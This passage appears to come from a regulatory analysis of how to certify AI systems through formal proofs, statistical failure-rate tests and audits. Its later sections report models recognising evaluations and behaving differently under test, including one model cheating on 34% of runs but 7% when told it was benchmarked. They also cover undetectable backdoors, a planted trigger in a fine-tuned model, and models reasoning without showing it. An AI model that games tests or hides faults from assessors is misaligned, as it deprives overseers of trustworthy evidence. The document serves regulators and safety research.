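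Andrew Dickson objected in an essay the same year that such a proof applies to the model of the world, not to the world itself. He doubted that anyone would soon have models of biology or human behaviour accurate enough to support strong guarantees. The ACAS Xu case supports him up to a point, since even a simple model of two aircraft depended on perfect sensors and an intruder that never turns. Supporters can answer that engineers rely on imperfect models for bridges and aircraft, and add safety margins for the errors. That answer is convincing where people can measure how wrong the model might be, but such errors are much harder to measure for persuasion or the misuse of knowledge.

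Tegmark has also argued for avoiding the need to verify large networks. In a talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, he suggested that developers could have an AI write an ordinary program, together with a proof that the program meets its specification, and deploy only the program instead of the network. He reported success rates of 27% in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, three programming languages used for such proofs, and expected the rates to rise soon. His group and the Beneficial AI Foundation are working to verify the messaging app Signal.

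Having an AI write an ordinary program and checking it with a verifier is a promising way to build software with a clear specification, such as a payment system or a login check. It doesn't help with tasks where nobody can write the rules, which is why people use machine learning for them. An AI could write a program that routes complaints, and a verifier could confirm that it always names a department, but nobody can specify which department is right for every complaint.

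### A size limit based on what people can check

A regulator that accepted only formal proof would in practice bring back a size limit. The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters. A language model with 70 billion parameters has about 500 times as many and can still fall below the European compute threshold. No model with systemic-risk duties could currently qualify for the exemption. It would mainly help small controllers and classifiers that are regulated because of where people use them.

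The new limit would still be better than a limit on compute or parameter count, because it would follow from what someone had established. It would depend on the architecture, the property being proved and the number of possible inputs. Bak and Tran note that rounding the inputs to a short list of values lets an engineer check every combination, whatever the network's size or architecture. With 100 values for each sensor and a million checks a second, the full check takes less than three hours for five sensors but about three million years for ten.

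Suppose a water company applies for an exemption for its pump controller, a network with 300 ReLUs and five sensors. The regulator could set these conditions:

- The regulator approves the list of properties, so that the company can't choose only the easy ones.
- A property on which the verifier times out counts as unproved.
- The company gives the regulator's assessor the network's parameters, and a second verifier or a separate proof checker confirms the result.
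- The proof covers the arithmetic and hardware that the company will use, with a margin for rounding.
- If the network's output affects its later inputs, the proof covers the whole sequence.

The last condition matters even for a pump. The company may prove that the network switches the pump off whenever the tank is more than 90% full, but if the pump takes a minute to stop and fills 15% of the tank in that time, the tank will overflow. Engineers can include the pump's delay in the proof and lower the cut-off.

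The complaint router as a whole can't pass such a test, because it contains a language model with billions of parameters and accepts free text. The company could prove that the router's output filter works, but it would have to count mistakes to show how often the router picks the wrong department.

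## Counting how many tests a rare failure requires

An applicant that can't prove how its system behaves can still test it on a sample of cases and calculate how high the failure rate could plausibly be. This produces a statistical certificate, which is a claim, at a stated confidence level, that the failure rate in the operating domain is below a limit δ. The number of tests needed depends mainly on how small δ is.

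### What a run of clean tests shows

Suppose the complaint router makes some serious error at an unknown rate p, and the company tests it on n complaints drawn independently from the operating domain. The chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^n. If a rate of δ or more would produce a clean result less than 1% of the time, the company can rule out such rates with 99% confidence:

(1 − δ)^n ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − δ) ≈ 4.6 / δ

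A limit of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes 4,603 clean tests, and a limit of 1 in a billion takes about 4.6 billion.

A good system can fail this test by bad luck. A router that errs once in 10,000 complaints is ten times better than a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires, but it has a 37% chance of being rejected for making at least one error in 4,603 tests. If the regulator allows one error, the company needs about 6,640 tests, and the chance of rejection falls to 14%. The regulator has to set the number of tests and permitted errors beforehand, because a company that may keep testing until it passes will eventually pass with almost any system.

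The tests also have to be independent. If the company rewords each of 100 complaints in 46 ways, it has 4,600 tests but evidence about only 100 complaints.

### The price of Hoeffding's inequality

Hoeffding's inequality is a more general way to bound an average. If t is the margin between the measured rate and the true one, and α is the accepted chance of being wrong, the required number of tests is:

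n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

At 99% confidence, a margin of 0.001 takes about 2.3 million tests, and a margin of 10^-9 takes 2.3 × 10^18.

| Limit or margin | Clean tests needed | Tests needed under Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 | 23,026 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 | 230 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.6 million | 2.3 trillion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10^18 |

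At a million tests a second, a computer would take 77 minutes to run the clean tests in the last row and about 73,000 years to run the Hoeffding tests.

The gap is so large because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold whatever the true rate is, including 50%, where results vary most from sample to sample. Results vary much less when failures are rare, but the bound does not reflect this. For common failures, the gap is small. If the router misroutes 61 of 1,000 complaints, the usual calculation puts the true rate below about 8%, and Hoeffding's puts it below 11%.

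### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers met this problem long before they had to certify neural networks. The usual aviation target for a catastrophic failure is no more than 10^-9 per hour of flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that nobody can demonstrate such a rate by testing. To show it with 99% confidence, one machine would have to run without failure for about 525,000 years, or a thousand machines for 525 years. They also rejected running several separately written programs and taking a vote, because the developer would have to show that the programs don't fail together, which takes just as much testing.

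Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. They showed that if the only evidence about a program is that it has run for t hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research institute RAND. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, and any change to the software would raise doubts about the miles already driven.

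Aviation authorities avoid the problem by relying on other evidence, such as traceable requirements and code reviews, which have no equivalent for the parameters of a large neural network.

### Levy and Perl's two stages

Levy and Perl propose to bring aviation's numerical limits to AI. First, a public authority sets δ, the highest failure rate allowed, and the domain in which the system must meet it, including how much noise or rewording it must tolerate. They compare δ to a speed limit, which reflects the number of accidents that society will accept in return for mobility. Then the developer estimates the failure rate with the statistical tools RoMA and gRoMA, and the system passes only if the upper bound on that rate is no higher than δ.

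Neither tool requires structural access, so an outside body can repeat the test without seeing the model's parameters. The developer must repeat it after any material change to the system or its domain.

The first stage is the better half of the proposal because it makes regulators state openly how much failure they will accept. A drafter could adopt that stage and use a plain count of failures for the second.

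### How RoMA and gRoMA estimate a failure rate

RoMA is meant to estimate rare failures from a few hundred or a few thousand samples. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, describe it for networks that classify images:

1. **Sampling.** The tester takes one image that the network classifies correctly and makes many randomly altered copies, each within a fixed distance of the original. For each copy, she records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong label.
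2. **Normality test.** She checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, using the Anderson–Darling test, which is sensitive to the ends of the curve.
3. **Transformation.** If they don't, she applies the Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each score x with (x^λ − 1)/λ, or with ln(x) if λ is 0. Software picks the λ that brings the scores closest to a bell curve. She then repeats the normality test, and if the scores fail again, RoMA gives no result.
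4. **Tail estimate.** She works out how many standard deviations separate the average score from a cut-off, and reads the share of the bell curve beyond it from a standard formula.

In one example with 10,000 altered copies, the average score was 0.499, the standard deviation 0.059 and the cut-off 0.6. The cut-off is (0.6 − 0.499) / 0.059 ≈ 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so about 4% of the copies should fail.

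A wrong answer with confidence below the cut-off doesn't count as a failure, because Levy and Katz expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when its confidence is low. An applicant would have to show that its system gives this warning. Levy and Perl use δ for both this cut-off and the failure limit, so a drafter should use a different letter for each.

RoMA needs the transformation for most images, because fewer than 13% of 10,000 test images had normally distributed scores before it was applied. Even with the transformation, RoMA gave a result for only 82% of cases in one experiment and 90% in another. An applicant that left out the remaining cases could be leaving out the most dangerous images.

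gRoMA extends the method from single images to whole categories by averaging RoMA's results over a sample. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, used 100 images in each of ten categories and found average scores between 99.52% for cats and ships and 99.91% for aeroplanes. The aeroplane images were mostly of one model, the Airbus A320-200, so that score covers a narrower range of inputs than its label suggests.

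These averages leave out the network's ordinary mistakes, because gRoMA skips any image that the network already misclassifies. The network classified 93.7% of its test images correctly. Counting the other 6.3% as failures would raise the failure rate from about 0.5% to about 7%.

The error margin is also much weaker than it looks. Levy and colleagues set it at 5 percentage points, about ten times the failure rate they measured. They used Hoeffding's inequality but assumed that every image's score lies within five standard deviations of the average. Without that assumption, scores can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and with 100 images the inequality guarantees only that the chance of the true average being more than 5 points below the measured one is at most 61%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 921 images.

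### What the accuracy figures cover

Levy and Perl report that on small networks such as ACAS Xu's, RoMA's estimates came within 1% of exact counts and took less than 16 minutes. But the two figures come from different networks in the experiment, which Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) describe in *Towards Robust LLMs*.

RoMA's estimates were close to the exact failure rates on six small artificial networks, where those rates ranged from about 11% to 95%. On one network, the exact rate was 10.60% and RoMA's estimate was 9.64%. RoMA underestimated the failure rate on four of the six, which is the dangerous direction of error for a certificate. On five ACAS Xu networks, RoMA estimated failure rates between 0.8% and 2.8% in 10 to 15 minutes, but these estimates could not be checked because the exact count was still unfinished after 24 hours.

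The language test had a similar limitation. Levy and colleagues replaced single letters in film-review sentences and had two versions of BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model, classify each sentence as positive or negative. The scores failed the normality test even after transformation. RoMA's estimates from 500 sentences were still close to the results for the full set of 1,821: 94.44% compared with 94.61% for one version, and 93.94% compared with 93.84% for the other. Levy and Perl quote the larger difference, 0.17%. These results are encouraging for failure rates of 5 or 6%, but a tester can measure such rates well enough by counting.

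None of this supports a claimed failure rate of 10^-9. An error of one percentage point is ten million times as large as that rate. On a bell curve, a failure rate of 10^-9 corresponds to a cut-off six standard deviations above the average, but a sample of 1,000 scores will rarely include one more than four above it, so the normality test can't check the shape of the curve near the cut-off. Small errors also matter much more that far out. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than the estimate, a failure rate of 10^-9 becomes about 25 × 10^-9.

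Suppose that a network misreads one altered image in a million because of a flaw unrelated to the general spread of its scores. A sample of 1,000 images will miss the flaw 99.9% of the time. The rest of the scores may form a perfect bell curve, so RoMA could give a rate of 10^-9 when the true rate is a thousand times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and lead to the approval of an unsafe system. They also limit their method to accidental faults, which excludes deliberate attacks.

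### A rate per image is not a rate per hour

Levy and Perl illustrate their scheme with the camera in a car's automatic braking system. They adopt the aviation limit of 10^-9 failures per hour, but compare it with the share of altered images that the network misreads, which is a rate per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If the network misread each image independently with probability 10^-9, it would misread one about every 9,300 hours. To meet the hourly limit, that probability would have to be below 10^-14.

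Real images are not independent. One misread image may do no harm if the next 29 are read correctly, but glare that hides a pedestrian in one image will probably hide her in the next 29 too. The regulator should therefore set δ per hour, per journey or per decision, depending on where the harm occurs, and the tester should count failures in the same unit.

Levy and Perl use the braking case to demonstrate the procedure, but they do not test a network or give a number of images or a measured failure rate. They mention that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size for 10^-9 in advance, but they do not do the calculation. It gives 2.3 × 10^18 samples, which is too many for the developer to test.

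### Forecasting from the worst cases

One way to learn more from each test is to measure how close each harmless result came to being a failure. A language model can give different answers to the same request, so each request has its own probability, p, of producing the harmful behaviour, even if the first answer is a refusal. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) take the ten requests with the highest p and extrapolate from them to a larger number of requests.

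They found that, among the worst requests, −ln(p) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a p of 1 in a million and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 1 in 10,000. Then −ln(p) has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the pattern continues, it will be 6.1 for the worst request in 10,000 (a p of about 1 in 460) and 4.1 for the worst in 100,000 (about 1 in 60). A tester who saw no failures in 1,000 requests would therefore have good reason to expect trouble at 100,000.

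For 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the highest p among 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

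Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test with sampled answers, Jones and colleagues correctly forecast in three-quarters of cases whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. They extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude and did not test what happens when users start sending different kinds of request.

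A method that is often wrong by a factor of ten can't certify that a system meets a precise limit, but it is still good for rejecting applications because it can show that a test with no failures was too small. A regulator could require the forecast to cover the number of requests expected in a year and to be at least 100 times lower than the limit.

### Sampling from a deliberately worse model

Importance sampling makes failures common enough to count, then corrects for having done so. The tester creates an altered model that fails more often, and gives each of its failures a weight equal to the probability of that answer under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one:

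estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ (original probability / altered probability), summed over the failures

Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model gives it once in five. Each failure of the altered model has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005. If the altered model fails 200 times in 1,000 attempts, the original model's estimated failure rate is 200 × 0.0005 / 1,000 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. Testing the original model 1,000 times would probably have produced no failures.

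In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) created altered versions of five small open models by changing their internal activity. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000.

They also showed that testing a single answer to each request can be misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each of 313 harmful requests, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. After 10,000 answers to each, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

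Rewording a request could change the risk by far more than any error in estimating it. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated rate for Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of 25 innocent rewordings. Angell and colleagues could still use 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, but both groups came from the same source.

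Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by training an altered version of the model to produce them. They used GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token in a short text, because the researchers could calculate the true probabilities of such events down to 10^-9. Plain sampling would need about 10^11 runs to estimate a probability of 10^-9 to within about 10%.

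For events with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7 in texts of 50 tokens, the method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability within a factor of ten 95% of the time, while plain sampling needed 92 million. Training the altered model took another 38,400 samples for each event, but the method was still more than 800 times as efficient overall. The advantage shrank for events that required three tokens to appear together. Including training, the method was at best 11 times as efficient when the tokens could come in any order, and it was less efficient than plain sampling for the less rare combinations.

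These savings are impressive, but the estimate can be far too low if the altered model fails in only some of the ways the original can. Suppose the original model can delete a customer's records by two routes, one with odds of 1 in a million and the other 1 in 100 million. If the altered model takes only the rarer route, the tester will probably see consistent results and report a rate about 100 times too low. Yang and colleagues state that a tester can't certify from the observed weights that the altered model covers the routes nobody has seen. The tester also needs structural access and an exact definition of the failure, and has to repeat the work for each prompt.

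### Reachability certificates

A reachability certificate replaces tests with a calculation of every state a system can reach. If none of those states is dangerous, the system can't fail, however long it runs.

Suppose a tank loses 20% of its water every minute and a pump then adds at most one metre. If the water is now no more than five metres deep, a minute later it will be no deeper than 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5 metres. The same calculation applies to every later minute, including far more of them than anyone could test, so the tank will never overflow if it is more than five metres tall.

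A version of this method also works for systems that behave partly at random. The engineer looks for a danger score that is never negative, is at least 1 in every dangerous state, and never rises on average from one step to the next. The chance of ever reaching a dangerous state is then no higher than the starting score. A starting score of 0.001 limits that chance to 1 in 1,000 for the whole run, so the engineer doesn't have to convert a rate per input into a rate per hour.

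Both versions require equations that describe how the system changes from step to step, and bounds on everything that could disturb it. Engineers have these for tanks and aircraft. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) want to apply the same theory to language models by treating the internal activity at each layer as a state that the next layer transforms. But they write that these steps are so complex that people can rarely predict or certify the result by inspecting them.

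One proposal is to correct the model while it runs. A simple formula estimates some feature, such as how negative a text is, from the model's internal activity. If the estimate leaves its permitted range, a controller makes the smallest change that brings it back. In the reported experiments, this made Llama-3-8B's text less negative but no less natural, and slowed a simulated robot without reducing its success at tasks.

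The correction guarantees that the reading at that layer stays within its range, but the reading is only an estimate of the behaviour, so a text could still be cruel. Amo Alonso and Pavone do not bound how often this happens, so an applicant can't yet use the method to show that a language model meets a failure limit.

### Which failure limits an applicant can afford

For most applicants, the main cost is checking whether each answer was right. Suppose the router's company pays staff $2 to check each complaint. Testing against a limit of 1 in 1,000 would cost about $9,200, and against 1 in 10,000 about $92,000. A limit of 1 in a million would bring the cost to $9.2 million, which a company could avoid only by marking answers automatically, and a limit of 1 in a billion would bring it to $9.2 billion.

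A regulator can therefore reasonably ask for a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 from a low-stakes system, or 1 in 10,000 if many people use it. For ordinary misrouting, which only delays a reply, a limit of 10% may be enough. The company could meet that limit with the 61 errors in 1,000 complaints mentioned above.

The amount of testing required rises quickly with the stakes, as gas leaks show. Suppose the regulator wants the router to misdirect no more than 1 in 1,000 reports of a leak, and one complaint in 10,000 is such a report. The company needs 4,603 real reports, so it must collect about 46 million complaints, which would take 88 years at 10,000 a week. Staff could write imitation reports, but these might lack whatever makes a real one confusing. It would take much less work to pass every complaint that mentions gas to a person, which the severity condition calls for anyway, and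 to test whether the software ever fails to do so.

Statistical tests can't establish that a braking system or an aircraft fails less than 10^-9 times per hour. Such a system should not get an exemption on test results alone, whatever method the applicant used to reduce the number of tests. The same is true of a general-purpose model that might help someone cause mass casualties. If it answers a billion requests a day, it would fail about once a day even at a failure rate of 1 in a billion.

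## Finding what tests miss and resisting gaming

A statistical certificate is only as reliable as the test cases behind it. A system with a dangerous fault can pass because testing never included the inputs that trigger it. A dishonest developer can also arrange for a system to pass, and the regulator sees the same good result in either case.

### A fault that no test result can show

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) proved in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* that a sound model and a faulty one can score identically on every test of their outputs. Their proof uses an input feature that never appears in the test data.

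Suppose the complaint router has a filter that scores each complaint and alerts a person if the score is above zero. The company is choosing between two versions. Each bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false:

Filter A: score = 2 × (mentions an injury) − 1

Filter B: score = 2 × (mentions an injury) − 1 − 3 × (quotes a recall number)

The company has never recalled a product, so no test complaint quotes a recall number.

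| Complaint | Filter A | Filter B | In the test data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late parcel | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| Injury | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Injury, with a recall number | 1 | −2 | No |

The filters give the same output for every test complaint, so they have the same accuracy, calibration error, Brier score and conformal coverage. After the company's first recall, filter B misses complaints from injured customers who quote the recall number. A fault like this can arise without anyone planting it, because training never corrects the weight on a feature that is absent from the training data, and that weight may stay near its random starting value.

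In general, the faulty model's score is the sound model's score plus W × v(x), where W is a weight and v is a feature that equals zero throughout the test. Shakhovska and colleagues can make the faulty model less accurate in use than the sound one, by any margin under 50 percentage points, by choosing W and making the feature common enough. In their numerical check, accuracy fell from 82% to 41% once the feature appeared. Any test that relies only on the earlier outputs will flag the faulty model as often as the sound one. A test that wrongly flags 5% of sound models will therefore catch only 5% of faulty ones, which is no better than chance.

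The mathematics is simple, since two models that agree on every test case can't be told apart by those cases. The theorem is still useful to a regulator because it shows that an applicant can't get around the problem by using a more sophisticated measure, such as conformal coverage.

A second theorem covers features that are rare but not absent. If the feature's variance in the test data is at most ε², the difference between the two models' results shrinks to zero with ε. In the researchers' check, coverage differed by less than half a percentage point for ε up to 0.1. For a feature that is either present or absent, an ε of 0.1 means it appears in about 1% of cases. Larger samples help with such features, but as slowly as they do with any rare failure.

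Shakhovska and colleagues prove that such pairs of models exist, but they describe their construction as a single hard case and don't claim that deployed models typically contain one. Their theorem concerns only what someone can certify before conditions change, so it doesn't cover monitoring after deployment. Once the recall begins, staff can see that filter B is ignoring injured customers. A tester who thought to invent a recall number would have found the fault earlier, as would an inspector who could read the −3 in the formula.

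Reading a language model's parameters is much less informative. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to predict which Telegram messages people would forward most, and planted a trigger phrase in some of the training messages. Adding the phrase to a message then produced the wrong prediction almost every time, while coverage on clean messages stayed at 88 to 90%. Checking which words influenced the model's predictions didn't reveal the trigger either, because none of the messages used in the check contained it. A similar audit had worked on a simpler model, in which an auditor can read the weight on every word, even words that don't appear in the test. Structural access to a language model therefore doesn't guarantee that an auditor will find a dormant fault.

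### Volkswagen's diesel cars

A manufacturer can also deliberately make a product behave differently in tests than in use. Between 2008 and 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software switched on full emissions control only when it detected an official laboratory test. Those tests followed a fixed pattern, so the software could recognise them from signs such as a steering wheel that stayed still while the car was running. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as US rules allowed.

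Volkswagen's diesel cars had passed the official emissions tests and would have passed more tests of the same kind. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, exposed the problem by having West Virginia University measure emissions during ordinary driving. The organisation expected American diesel cars to be fairly clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe, so it wasn't looking for fraud. Volkswagen blamed technical faults when the results came out in 2014, and admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next models.

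US law already banned such "defeat devices", and Volkswagen had paid a $120,000 fine over them in 1974. The ban allowed regulators to punish a company whose cars had technically passed the tests, although it didn't prevent the fraud. A drafter should include a similar ban on any design that makes a system behave better under assessment than in use.

A dishonest developer could hide a fault in a neural network more thoroughly than Volkswagen hid its emissions cheating. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no practical test of its outputs will detect. For certain simple kinds of model, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the parameters and the training data, and the attacker need only control the random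 numbers used in training.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to detect a test, but language models can learn to detect one without anyone intending it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. To measure it, Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity review transcripts from an automated audit. A judge then scored how far the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. Claude Mythos 5.2's score reached the threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), reports these figures and criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

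Another LessWrong user, peralice (2026), measured one such effect in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task with an obvious opportunity to do so. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most of the other traps in peralice's benchmark, yet it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but a regulator who relied on the 7% would approve a system that cheats on that task about five times as often when the prompt doesn't mention a benchmark.

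Other researchers have found much smaller effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on their behaviour, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high rate of recognition therefore does not prove that test results are wrong, though it does make them harder to rely on. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being evaluated so often that the results would have been unreliable.

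Small models can also tell when they are being tested, though there is conflicting evidence on how this ability changes with size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it grows with size according to a power law across four model families. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models more closely spaced in size and found no such pattern. Within a family, the signal of evaluation awareness sometimes weakened as models grew. The signal was also consistently stronger in the models' internal activity than in their visible behaviour, so a tester who sees only outputs may underestimate the ability.

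*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) studied models with fewer than 14 billion parameters and found that, to recognise tests, the smaller ones relied more on a prompt's layout and the larger ones more on the situation it described. The researchers took 200 prompts that the models readily identified as tests, reworded them and adjusted the models' internal activity, which changed the models' behaviour in about 71% of cases. An applicant with a small model therefore can't skip this check, but may find it easier to disguise the test.

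Tests often contain clues that they are tests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) lists clues that Needham and colleagues had identified, including vocabulary specific to evaluations, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal exchanges. The complaint router is easy to test without such clues, because a tester can submit complaints through the same web form as customers. An agent that manages a company's accounts is much harder to test this way. The tester would have to invent years of plausible emails and invoices, and one mistake might reveal that they are fake.

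### Passing without being predictable

Most gaming does not require hidden behaviour. An applicant can choose an operating domain in which its system does well and then use the system elsewhere. Suppose the router misroutes 2% of complaints about parcels and 15% of all others, and its company applies for an exemption covering parcels only. If 40% of incoming complaints are about something else and the router handles those too, its error rate in use is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 15% = 7.2%. Narrowing the domain is legitimate if the software refuses everything outside it, so the regulator should ask for the share of inputs refused and check a random sample of accepted ones. Both checks depend on the company keeping complete logs.

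Applicants who know the test questions can train their models on them. A developer that fine-tunes its router on 1,000 published test complaints may get nearly all of them right and be no better at routing new ones. The remedy is to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly. Suppose the regulator has 10,000 complaints and draws 1,000 at random for each application. After ten applications, it will have used about 65% of them, and applicants who kept copies could build up a training set. It is safer to use complaints that customers wrote after the developer fixed the model's parameters, but staff then have to label a new set for each application. Secrecy also makes badly written questions harder to challenge, and it doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

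An applicant can make its system more predictable by making it less useful. A router that passes every complaint to a person never misroutes one, and a chatbot that answers every medical question with "please see a doctor" is easy to predict. To discourage this, the regulator can require the system to resolve a minimum share of cases, as judged by the people who needed an answer. The minimum has to suit the task, because a system that refuses often may be right to do so, and if the minimum is too high, developers will have to make their systems guess.

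A company can get around a failure limit by splitting up its system if the limit applies to each part separately. Suppose the limit is one failure in 1,000 uses, and a company divides its system into ten programs that each fail exactly that often. If every case passes through all ten and the failures are independent, about 1% of cases go wrong, which is ten times the limit. In its draft guidelines on Article 6(3), the Commission already considers the joint output of connected systems, and a predictability exemption should apply its failure limit to that joint output. This is harder when different companies supply the programs, because each company may not know what the others' programs do with its program's output.

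If applicants choose and pay their own certifiers, a lenient certifier will attract more business. Applicants can also pass by luck if they take the test repeatedly. A router whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 1% chance of passing a test at 99% confidence, but a 50% chance of passing at least once in 69 independent attempts. The regulator can prevent both problems by assigning the certifier, collecting the fee itself and requiring applicants to register every attempt before it starts. It could also have a second certifier repeat some of the tests. But few people may be qualified to assess a frontier model, and many of them may have worked for its developer or hope to.

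### Random checks while people use the system

Inspecting a system's decisions in ordinary use is the nearest equivalent of measuring a car's emissions on the road. The regulator should choose which decisions to check, without telling the company beforehand. Suppose the router's company reports an error rate of 6%, and each month an inspector checks 200 randomly chosen complaints. At 6% she should find about 12 errors. If she opens an investigation whenever she finds 20 or more, an honest company will face one in about 2% of months, and a company whose real rate is 12% will face one in about 84%.

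Random checks can reveal a frequent failure even if nobody knows its cause, so they work well against both accidental faults and deliberate cheating. They usually miss rare failures, however. Those 200 checks a month, or 2,400 a year, have only a 21% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10,000 complaints. They also find problems only after someone has suffered them, so they can't replace advance testing where one failure could kill people. For a general-purpose model, inspectors would also need access to private conversations, and many harmful answers would be hard to recognise from the text alone.

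### Inspecting the model and its training data

Structural access lets an inspector look for faults that the sampled outputs don't show. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses two modified copies of the model. The first copy turns a record of the model's internal activity into a written description, and the second reconstructs the activity from that description alone. The researchers train both to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, so the description has to carry information about the original. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention it. However, the training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so an inspector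 needs other evidence to confirm them.

If an applicant has fine-tuned an open model, an inspector can compare it with the original. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared models this way, neuron by neuron, which helped auditors find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden, including backdoors. Most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A regulator should therefore be sceptical if an applicant offers its model's failure on a knowledge test as proof that the model can't help with an attack.

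Inspectors may come to need these tools more, because models' outputs are becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks, which has proved difficult, to building safety tools that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. Anthropic already runs monitors that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.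 An inspector can use these tools to find reasons for refusing an application, but finding no problems with them isn't good evidence for granting it.

Controlling the training data can prevent some faults. The router's company could keep a signed copy of every complaint used in fine-tuning, and the regulator's assessor could check where the complaints came from and repeat the training. The assessor should also choose the random numbers used in training, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker may need to control only those. These measures are practical for a small fine-tuning set but much harder for a frontier model, whose training data is too large for anyone to read and whose training is too expensive to repeat. Even a complete record may not help if a few hundred poisoned documents look ordinary, or if the developer started from someone else's model.

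### Liability for false statements

The applicant knows some facts that are hard for anyone else to discover, such as how many earlier tests it failed. The regulator can require a named executive to sign a statement about these facts, and penalise the company if the statement is false. Suppose an exemption saves a company $1 million and a false statement has a 5% chance of being discovered. The fine must be more than $20 million for lying to cost more on average than it saves. Random checks and protection for whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery, so a smaller fine can have the same effect.

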